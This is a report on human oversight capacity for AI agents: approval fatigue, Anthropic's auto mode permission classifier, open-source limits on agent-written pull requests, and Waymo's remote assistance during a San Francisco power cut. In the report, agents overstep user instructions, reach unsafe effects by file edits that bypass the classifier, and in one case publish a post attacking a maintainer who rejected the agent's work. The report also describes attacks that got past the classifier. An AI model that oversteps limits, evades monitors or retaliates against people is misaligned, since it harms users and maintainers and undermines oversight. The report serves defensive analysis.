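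Turan states that the fatigue curve was assumed, not measured. The rise and fall follows from that assumption, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The rise and fall also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest requests first, extra low-risk requests would come last and would not worsen the review of the others. But approval requests arrive through the day, and a reviewer can't save attention for a dangerous one without knowing when it will come. The same curve would also let someone hide a dangerous request behind many harmless ones.

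### What people caught in a long session

Anthropic has since published figures that roughly show what a real curve looks like. It hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

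The drop is in the direction Turan assumes, but Turan's reviewer starts out catching everything, while Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Sending such a reviewer fewer requests would help a little, but most of the answers would still not be real reviews. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. People who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers may have answered a disproportionate share of the late prompts. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm their own projects.

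People judge requests better when that is their only task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

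Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth design had the same facts as the log plus a sentence stating their combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and volunteers who used it approved 24.2%. This last improvement is uncertain because, after adjustment, the range of plausible differences includes zero. Hossain and colleagues had only 20 people per design and did not register their analysis in advance.

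Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different people and different requests, but one likely reason for the gap is that it is hard to stay alert for something rare. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while the testers saw only one unsafe request in a whole session.

Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the combined summary. If reviews at the fifty-agent company also took about twice as long, six minutes instead of three, its limit would fall from 48 agents to about 24.

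### Letting rules and a classifier decide routine requests

The main remedy for approval fatigue is to send reviewers fewer requests, so that they see mostly cases that need judgment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one set of rules always blocks dangerous actions, another approves low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

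Fixed rules work for actions that somebody can name in advance, such as reading a file, but less well for a command that is harmless in one place and destructive in another. A classifier, here a language model that judges each action in context, can handle many of these commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed approval designs and found that screening by risk was the only one claimed to combine little fatigue with high security. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of such a system on 24 March, so the survey's statement in May 2026 that no product used this design is no longer true, and may not have been true then.

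Auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Read-only tools run immediately, as do actions that the user's rules allow, although the system ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to start a subagent, goes to the classifier.

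The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the system ends the run.

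In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, the quick step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, however, adding the second step raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. The 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different.

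Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It was the built-in starting mode on every plan by version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

For the fifty-agent company, a classifier would lower the number of requests per agent in the staffing formula. If it settled nine in ten requests, each agent would need a person 0.2 times an hour instead of twice, and the six reviewers could serve 480 agents instead of 48. The remaining requests would be the hard cases, however, so 480 is too optimistic. If each took nine minutes instead of three, the limit would be 160.

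### Errors that nobody sees

A drawback of using a classifier is that no person sees the actions it wrongly approves. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the user had not specified how far the agent could go, and found that 81.0% of the unsafe actions went ahead. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, mostly because the agent got the same effect by editing a project file. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it.

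Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and do not regard their figure as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version, in April. But the gap in coverage is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the classifier, because improving the classifier would not make the system check those file edits. The classifier may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, since Anthropic makes both.

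The best reply to the objection is that human errors go unseen too. When a tester approved a dangerous command, the record showed an ordinary approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and it did as well late in a session as early. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding them as a second check after it would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

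A classifier is also easier to correct than thousands of tired users, who can't be updated in a comparable way. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

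Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only sessions that one automated system flagged and another graded, so they exclude errors that both systems missed, which are the errors the objection is about.

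Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

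A company can find some of the classifier's errors by having a person check a random sample of the requests the classifier approved. The 480 agents would send 960 requests an hour, and checking one in a hundred at three minutes each would take a reviewer about half of each hour. These checks would come too late to stop an irreversible action, but they would give the company its own estimate of how often the classifier is wrong.

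Machine approval does not remove the need to limit the number of agents either. In Anthropic's test, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 11%, about an eighth as many. Suppose a company used the classifier to go from 48 agents to 480, and each agent proposed dangerous commands as often as before. There would be ten times as many dangerous commands, and more of them would get through than when people approved everything.

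## Apache DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests

An open-source project publishes its code and lets anyone propose changes, so unlike the fifty-agent company, it can't decide how many agents to start. Strangers run agents on their own machines and submit the results. The project can only decide which results to accept and how much time to spend on each.

Outside contributors propose changes as pull requests. Each one stays open until a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges it into the shared code or closes it. Contributors without write access to the repository depend on maintainers, who have it, to merge their changes. Reading a pull request takes a maintainer's time even if they reject it.

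Apache DataFusion is a query engine that developers build into other software to search and combine data. It belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. In a June report to the foundation's board, Apache DataFusion (2026) said it was struggling with review capacity "as always", so reviewers were already short of time before the autumn.

### From 300 open pull requests to 500

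Lamb (2026), one of the project's maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had sent more than 500 in total.

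Lamb had always felt that anyone who took the trouble to learn DataFusion and write a change deserved a review. The effort showed that the contributor cared about the project, and it limited how many changes needed review. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes effort as the same kind of filter when contributors sent changes to mailing lists, though one that did not guarantee good work and kept some people out.

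A coding agent removes most of the work of writing a pull request but little of the work of reviewing it. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human checking before submission. He infers this from the volume, and it is hard to see how one person could have thought carefully about 12 changes to a query engine in three hours. He also believes most of these authors mean well. Somebody who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may well expect the maintainers to be grateful.

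### Three open pull requests at a time

After a discussion among its members, Apache DataFusion limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests each. This concurrency limit uses a setting that GitHub introduced on 17 June 2026 and described in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A contributor with three open pull requests can't open another until a maintainer merges or closes one, or the contributor withdraws one.

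By Little's law, a limit on open pull requests also restricts how often a contributor can submit. If a contributor always has three open and maintainers take two weeks on average to decide on each, the contributor can submit 1.5 a week. If maintainers fall behind and take four weeks, the rate drops to 0.75 a week without anyone changing the limit. A fixed limit of 1.5 submissions a week would not adjust to the slower reviews.

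A contributor can get around the limit by closing pull requests early. The account that opened 12 in three hours could have done so under the limit by withdrawing earlier ones, though reviewers would never have had more than three of them waiting at once.

Lamb values the limit mainly because contributors now have to choose which changes matter most to them, and maintainers learn something about their motives when they explain the choice. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* gives much the same reason, that contributors make the first judgment about whether a change deserves attention before a maintainer sees it. When an agent can produce a change in seconds, that judgment may be the only part of the work that takes the contributor any time.

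Neither Lamb nor the project's contributor guide explains why the number is three. The most likely explanation comes from Apache Arrow, a related project that shares some members with DataFusion. In August, Nic Crane of Arrow found that contributors without write access had an average of 1.43 open pull requests each and a median of one, as amdatalakehouse reported in *Apache Data Lakehouse Weekly*. Crane argued that a limit of about three would restrict the few people who opened many pull requests but not hinder productive contributors. Jeffrey Vo took part in that discussion and raised the problem at DataFusion a few days later.

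WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, also set its limit at three, as did MapServer in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, chose seven because some of its important contributors have no write access and keep several changes open (Evgeni, *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*). GRASS, a mapping program, chose 20. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, intended that figure only to stop a single user from swamping the project, without affecting existing collaborators. These projects looked at how many pull requests ordinary contributors keep open and set the limit above that, rather than calculating it from their reviewers' hours as the staffing formula would require.

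The limit does not apply to people with write access, and it does not count drafts, which are pull requests the author has marked as unfinished. GitHub also lets a project exempt trusted outsiders without giving them write access, by putting them on a bypass list. Choinière left the list empty at first so that the limit would still apply if an attacker took over a close collaborator's account.

A low limit may drive away contributors the project wants. Evgeni occasionally contributed to another project that had a limit of one, and he found it unpleasant and took it as a sign that he was not welcome. A limit of three is less likely to have this effect if most outsiders have only one pull request open, though an enthusiastic newcomer could reach it within a week.

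Another problem is that the limit counts pull requests, not their size. Apache DataFusion advises contributors to split anything over about 500 lines into several small pull requests, because reviewers struggle to find enough uninterrupted time for large ones. A contributor who follows this advice and splits a change into five parts can have only three of them open at once, whereas the same change sent as one large pull request would use only one of the three places. The exemption for drafts helps a little, because a contributor can put the whole design in a draft and submit the parts in turn.

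### Refusing unsupervised agents

The project's maintainers will also consider work done with AI only if a person has supervised that particular task, and they reject work from fully autonomous agents. Under an earlier version of the policy, which Lamb discussed under his GitHub name, alamb, authors were already expected to understand the main ideas of a change from end to end and to defend the design in review. The newer version adds an instruction for agents to open pull requests only under meaningful human oversight.

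This condition is hard to enforce when a pull request is opened. An agent may never read the policy, and a pull request looks the same whether or not a person has checked it. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports that in a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, about one in five contributors never mentioned that they had used AI. The condition is probably most useful as a reason maintainers can cite for quickly closing a pull request that they suspect nobody is supervising.

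Refusing an agent's pull request can also expose a maintainer to personal attacks. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library, closed an agent's pull request because the project had reserved that kind of task for people. The agent then looked up the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post that called him insecure and territorial.

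### Closing neglected work sooner

DataFusion's third measure is load shedding, which means deliberately dropping some work so that the rest gets done. Lamb used a script to label accounts that had opened many pull requests and probably put little effort into each. Maintainers then closed pull requests from these accounts much sooner if the contributor didn't answer review comments or replied with plainly unedited agent output.

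This way of choosing what to drop takes little effort. Maintainers can check whether an author is paying attention by asking a question, without judging the whole change. But they still have to do some reading before they can ask the first question, and a language model can write a plausible answer. An author who writes poor English and uses a model to polish replies could also look like an unsupervised agent.

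Lamb had long been reluctant to close other people's pull requests. He changed his mind when he came to see these contributors as effectively stealing his attention from others in the community.

The project automatically turns a pull request into a draft if it has had no activity for 14 days and has failing tests, conflicts with newer code or unanswered requests for changes. This removes it from the review queue and frees one of its author's three places, since drafts do not count toward the limit. Any pull request with no activity for 60 days is automatically marked as stale, then closed seven days later unless somebody comments.

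A pull request with no problems can therefore expire after 67 days if no reviewer gets to it, which resembles default-deny with a very long window. A broken one can stay open until day 81, because the notice that turns it into a draft counts as activity and restarts the clock. In both cases, one comment is enough to keep the pull request open, and an agent can post comments indefinitely.

### Running tests at the sender's expense

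Test machines were also in short supply. DataFusion runs automatic tests on each proposed change, and it used to do so on machines shared by all of the foundation's projects. In May 2026, the foundation's infrastructure team warned that the shared pool had spent weeks at or near its limit of 900 simultaneous jobs. The team named DataFusion as one of the five heaviest users over the previous week and threatened to restrict its use of the pool if the project had not made progress by 8 June.

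Oleks V (2026), replying on the project's behalf, reported that quick fixes had roughly halved daily use, from 113,000 minutes to 55,000. This is equivalent to going from 78 machines running continuously to 38. The foundation's threshold of 216,000 minutes over five days equals 30 machines. Oleks V also listed further options, including moving long tests to contributors' forks, as Spark, another Apache project, already did. A fork is a contributor's own copy of the repository, and tests run there use the computing allowance of the contributor's GitHub account.

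The autumn surge in pull requests made the shortage worse. Tests had once started within a minute or two, but Lamb recalls days when they took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion then moved the main tests to the forks, and the time to run tests in its own repository fell to minutes.

The project still runs a quick check of style and common errors on each pull request. It runs the full tests itself only just before merging a pull request into the shared code, because other changes may have altered that code since the pull request was opened. If 30 pull requests arrive in a day and maintainers merge ten, the project now runs the full tests on only those ten. Previously, it ran them on all 30, and often again each time an author revised one. The testing load now depends mainly on how many pull requests the project accepts, so outsiders can no longer increase it much by submitting more.

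Running tests on each contributor's own GitHub allowance probably helps mainly because contributors no longer compete for the same machines. If one account opens 12 pull requests in an afternoon, their tests queue behind each other under that account's allowance and don't delay anyone else's. The arrangement could also deter people from opening pull requests, but this effect is probably smaller because GitHub provides the allowance and contributors seldom pay for the tests.

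Of the four measures, this one has the clearest result. It works because contributors' machines can run tests as well as the foundation's can, and because the project can check the results by rerunning the tests before merging. Review is harder to hand back to contributors because, although the policy asks them to review their own changes, maintainers can't easily tell whether they have.

### Why the number kept rising

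In December, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he did not expect this to change. The total can rise even when every account keeps to the limit, because the project accepts up to three open pull requests from each account and the number of accounts is unlimited.

Suppose 200 outsiders have one open pull request each and five others have 20 each, for a total of 300. A limit of three would eventually reduce the five's pull requests from 100 to 15, and the total to 215. If the number of people with one open pull request then doubled to 400, the total would rise to 415, although nobody had exceeded the limit. DataFusion's situation may well be similar, since the number of first-time authors more than tripled and the limit doesn't affect those with a single pull request.

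A limit per person also can't help when many people send patches for the same problem. Several contributors sent DataFusion separate patches for how it handles subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch dealt with one special case and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design.

Lamb's figures can't show how fast the number of open pull requests would have risen without the limit. The project changed several things within a few months, so even a fall would have been hard to credit to any one of them. GitHub's totals of open pull requests also normally include drafts, so as the project turns neglected pull requests into drafts, the total can keep rising while the number awaiting review falls. Lamb doesn't report how many pull requests were ready for review or how long a careful contributor waited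 for an answer, before and after the change, and both figures are needed to judge the limit.

Reports from other projects are inconclusive. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, says the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says it keeps each user's pull requests to a number maintainers can handle. Both statements appear in GitHub's announcement, which was unlikely to quote a disappointed user. Evgeni reports no significant friction or benefit from SciPy's limit of seven, but he notes that SciPy's problem may be mild and that a limit of seven affects only extreme cases.

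The limit may have helped Lamb spend his time better even if the queue is no shorter. He now reviews pull requests after others approve them and before they are merged, and he asks for changes much more often. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and its final form made the change in behaviour easy to see. In another, he asked the author to read the AI-written comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the pull request went from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. These examples are good evidence that he reviews carefully, but they don't show that the limit gave him time to do so.

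### What the limit counts

GitHub applies the limit to each account because accounts are what it can identify. Pull requests that an AI agent opens on a person's behalf count towards that person's limit. If someone runs ten agents through one account, the agents therefore share a limit of three open pull requests, and starting more agents doesn't raise it.

The limit stops working if one person has several accounts. Someone with ten accounts gets 30 places, and the limit alone can't reveal that they all belong to the same person. Using many identities to gain a larger share is called a Sybil attack. Lamb does not report one against DataFusion, and the rise in first-time authors may simply mean more people are contributing, but such an attack would also look like a rise in new accounts.

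The limit applies to each repository separately, so even a user with one account could have three pull requests open in each of 167 repositories, or 501 in total, without exceeding it. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that would work across repositories. It also plans to let contributors exceed a limit automatically based on the account's age, membership of an organisation, or an earlier merged pull request in the same project. The merged pull request would be the hardest of these to fake, since a maintainer normally has to accept the work, while an account ages without any effort.

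A good record does not guarantee good intentions. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits reduce volume but do not solve the problem of trust. A limit on outsiders would not have stopped the xz backdoor or the Shai-Hulud worm, two well-known attacks on open-source software, because the malicious versions came from the accounts of developers whom others already trusted.

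### Projects that chose other rules

Godot, a free engine for making video games, considers review its largest bottleneck (Godot, 2026). New contributors, defined as those with three or fewer merged pull requests, need explicit permission from maintainers to submit a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code, though they can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. The project also bans autonomous agents.

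This rule is harder to evade with extra accounts, because each new account stays restricted until maintainers have merged four of its pull requests. But it restricts every newcomer, however few changes they send. Requests for permission also take up maintainers' time, although a short description of a feature is much quicker to assess than the finished code.

Some projects no longer accept any outside pull requests. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside pull requests, a policy its creator, Steve Ruiz, announced in January and repeated five months later. According to Latent Space, he attributed the decision to changes in how his team writes code, in the social habits around contributing, and in security. Danjou reports a simpler argument from Ruiz, that he has little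 reason to want a stranger to write code if writing it has become the easy part.

Closing a project to outsiders protects its reviewers completely, at least for now. But DataFusion recruits its reviewers from among its contributors, so closing may leave it with fewer maintainers in five years. The project's June report mentions continued efforts to add people with write access, and its guide suggests that contributors review someone else's pull request while they wait for a review. Lamb believes that his old habit of answering everyone helped build a strong community.

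The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, removed a reason to send low-quality work when they stopped paying people who reported security flaws. They had offered the payments for seven years, but fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be real. By April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the worthless AI reports had stopped and that more and more good ones were arriving, nearly all made with AI. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the change.

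### How short review capacity is elsewhere

DataFusion is only one project, and Lamb is not a neutral source because he wants more reviewers, but surveys suggest that the shortage of reviewers is common. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Of these, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since AI coding tools arrived, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

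CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review. A shortage of human reviewers is good for its business, so there is reason for some caution about the 45%. The figures are also respondents' own impressions, and 24% said their organisations tracked no measure of code review.

The Linux Foundation survey found that large projects had more trouble coping, even though they have more people to share the work. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. They also complained most about slow reviews, and they worried more about burnout than about the code. Their estimate combines low-quality and AI-generated changes, so it can't show how many of the AI-generated changes were low-quality.

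Projects also don't seem to bring in more reviewers when agents produce more. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. The share is close to 90% if it includes cases where one person reviewed the work without changing it. Even in small teams with more than 30 such pull requests in the period, most went to one reviewer.

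That study describes a different situation from DataFusion's. The reviewer had often started the agent and knew what it was supposed to do, and the median repository had only one or two such pull requests in three months. The data also predate the flood by a year. Projects merged pull requests at about the same rate whether one person handled them (about 81%) or several did (80%). Raida and Hou did not check whether the merged code caused problems later.

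At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew. Something similar may be happening across GitHub, where the number of merged pull requests grew from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million in 2026. The time people spend on careful review probably didn't grow as much.

One possible solution is to use AI for reviewing too. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already used it to help check incoming changes, and people who use AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes having coding agents sort batches of incoming pull requests. If a 40% saving held at DataFusion, the same reviewers could handle about 67% more pull requests, which is roughly the increase from 300 open to 500. But the survey's figure is a self-reported average,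 and the survey also found that savings shrink as the work gets harder.

Lamb is wary of going further. He sees maintainers approve changes apparently because an agent has approved them, and he thinks this is lowering the quality of the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Lamb complains most about code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has. He sees this often, and an agent that checks its own work would probably miss it.

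Willison has had a better experience with LLM, a tool he maintains for working with language models. The flood of AI-assisted pull requests has been much less of a burden than he feared, because he uses recent models to pick out the most useful fixes. One release included work from 12 authors, nearly all of it AI-assisted. He treats such pull requests as bug reports, so he can use the information without feeling obliged to accept the code. That approach may suit DataFusion too, but somebody who understands the query engine would still have to decide on the right fix.

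## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software can't resolve something with confidence, it can send a question to a person who may be thousands of miles away. A taxi that stops to wait for an answer blocks the street, whereas a pull request can wait a fortnight without getting in anyone's way. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent questions at about the same time that the people answering them fell behind.

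### How a car gets an answer

Waymo's remote assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes how an exchange between a car and an assistant works.

1. The software meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant with the right training for that kind of question.
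3. The assistant sends advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the software decides whether to use it.
4. The assistant goes back into a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

This takes seconds on average. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own driving decisions, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers, so a slow answer in those cases does little harm.

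Waymo's software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a confirmation request before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis, that the car then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request. A confirmation request is therefore much like an AI agent's approval request with no deadline, and the car may be stopped in the road while it waits.

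### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and over 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day, gives the same figures, which work out to about 43 cars per assistant. The ratio was probably somewhat different on the night of the power cut, when the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

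The ratio is a poor measure of how busy the assistants are. Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked, and the 70 assistants include a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police. More importantly, the staffing formula requires the number of requests per car and the time each answer takes. Waymo and its competitors treat their request rates as trade secrets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the senator wrote to refused to say how often their cars need help.

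Waymo plans its staffing from detailed records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. This should work well on days that resemble earlier ones.

### The evening of 20 December

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon, according to Waymo's filing to the commission. For several hours, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and the remote assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion.

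The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun sets around that time in late December and evening traffic was building, so the junctions may have become harder for the software to interpret.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This limited how many cars were moving at once, but it came nearly an hour after the surge began.

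Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo classed as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops rather than cars and includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo's cars made more than 7,000 crossings at dark traffic lights that day, so most crossings would have involved no long stop even if every long stop had happened at a dark light.

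The stops still did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's staff or tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and emergency workers moved two.

The overload also spread to the phone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. These callers could have told Waymo which cars to move first, so the company lost some of its best information for setting priorities.

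CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that mobile phone service failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. In its filing, Waymo does not mention this and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, in which the cars waited for confirmation as designed, but there were too many for its assistants to answer promptly.

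### Why an average ratio fails

A ratio such as 43 cars per assistant relies on cars needing help at different times. Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each needs help a share p of the time. If one car's difficulties have nothing to do with another's, the number needing help at any moment has an average of Np and a standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, of

√(Np(1 − p))

If 1,000 cars each need help 2% of the time, the average number needing help at once is 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The number will seldom go above 30, so a company with 30 assistants can nearly always respond immediately to every car that needs help.

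Cars that meet the same difficulty send correlated requests. If ρ is the correlation between any two cars, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the standard deviation becomes

√(Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 4.4 to about 32. The average is still 20, but two standard deviations above it is now over 80 instead of 29. Records from a few quiet weeks might not show the correlation, because it may appear only when something affects many cars at once.

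A bigger fleet would not help either, because the advantage of large teams depends on requests being unrelated. With a correlation of 0.05, an average of 200 cars in a fleet of 10,000 need help, with a standard deviation of over 300. Relative to the average, that is about the same variation as in a fleet of 1,000.

AI agents are especially likely to send correlated requests because many of them run the same software. If one Waymo car requests help at a junction, the next one probably will too. Human taxi drivers differ in what confuses them, and they can't send their questions to a shared pool.

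### A tenfold rise for an hour

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten assistants. Each car sends one request for every hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they are busy 83% of the time, and the average wait is about nine seconds.

Then the power fails, and for the next hour each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving, ten times as often as before. If every car got its answer immediately, the fleet would send about 10,000 requests an hour. The assistants can answer 20 a minute, or 1,200 an hour, and each car stays stopped until it gets an answer. After five minutes, about 500 cars are stopped.

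The number of stopped cars levels off at about 880 because a stopped car sends no new requests. The 120 cars still moving send 20 requests a minute, exactly as many as the assistants can answer. Each car now waits about 44 minutes for an answer, then drives for six minutes before it sends another request.

When the power comes back and each car again needs only one answer an hour, the assistants take about an hour and forty minutes to clear the backlog of questions. They could finish much sooner if cars cancelled their questions once the lights were working.

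The fleet sends about 168,000 requests in an ordinary week, so even the full 9,000 extra requests would raise the weekly total by only about 5%. A company that planned from that total would have no reason to change its staffing, even though most of its cars would be blocking the road for an hour.

### Fan-out: how many robots one person can serve

Researchers who study how people control groups of robots use an older measure of capacity, called fan-out:

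fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs a person again. Waiting time is how long it then stands idle before the person gets to it, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it. With ten minutes of neglect time, 30 seconds of interaction and no waiting, fan-out is 10 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or 21, because the person has time to help 20 other robots while one works for ten minutes.

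If each robot also waits for one minute, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 7.7. This may seem too low, because a waiting robot takes none of the person's time. At 30 seconds per robot, the person could still attend to 23 robots in each cycle, which now lasts 11.5 minutes.

The lower number makes more sense as a measure of how many robots are standing still. A robot that waits for a minute and gets help for half a minute is idle for 1.5 of every 11.5 minutes, or 13% of the time. On average, one robot is idle in a group of 7.7, and nearly three are idle in a group of 21. Idle cars matter more to a robotaxi company than busy assistants, because each stopped car may be blocking a junction.

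In the example with 1,000 cars, fan-out is above 90 on an ordinary day. During the power cut, neglect time is six minutes and a car waits 44 minutes for an answer, so fan-out falls to about 1.1. A company that measured neglect time only on ordinary days would calculate the higher fan-out and might assign 90 cars to each assistant.

Fan-out is also awkward to use for setting a limit, because adding robots lengthens the waits, which lowers the number of robots that one person can serve. Before choosing a fleet size, the company has to estimate the wait at each possible size, for a bad day as well as a normal one.

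### Reducing the number of requests

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars need help from remote assistants. It can now mark an area as having no power, which gives the cars there more information and reduces their requests about dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, went further in March 2026, telling city officials that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

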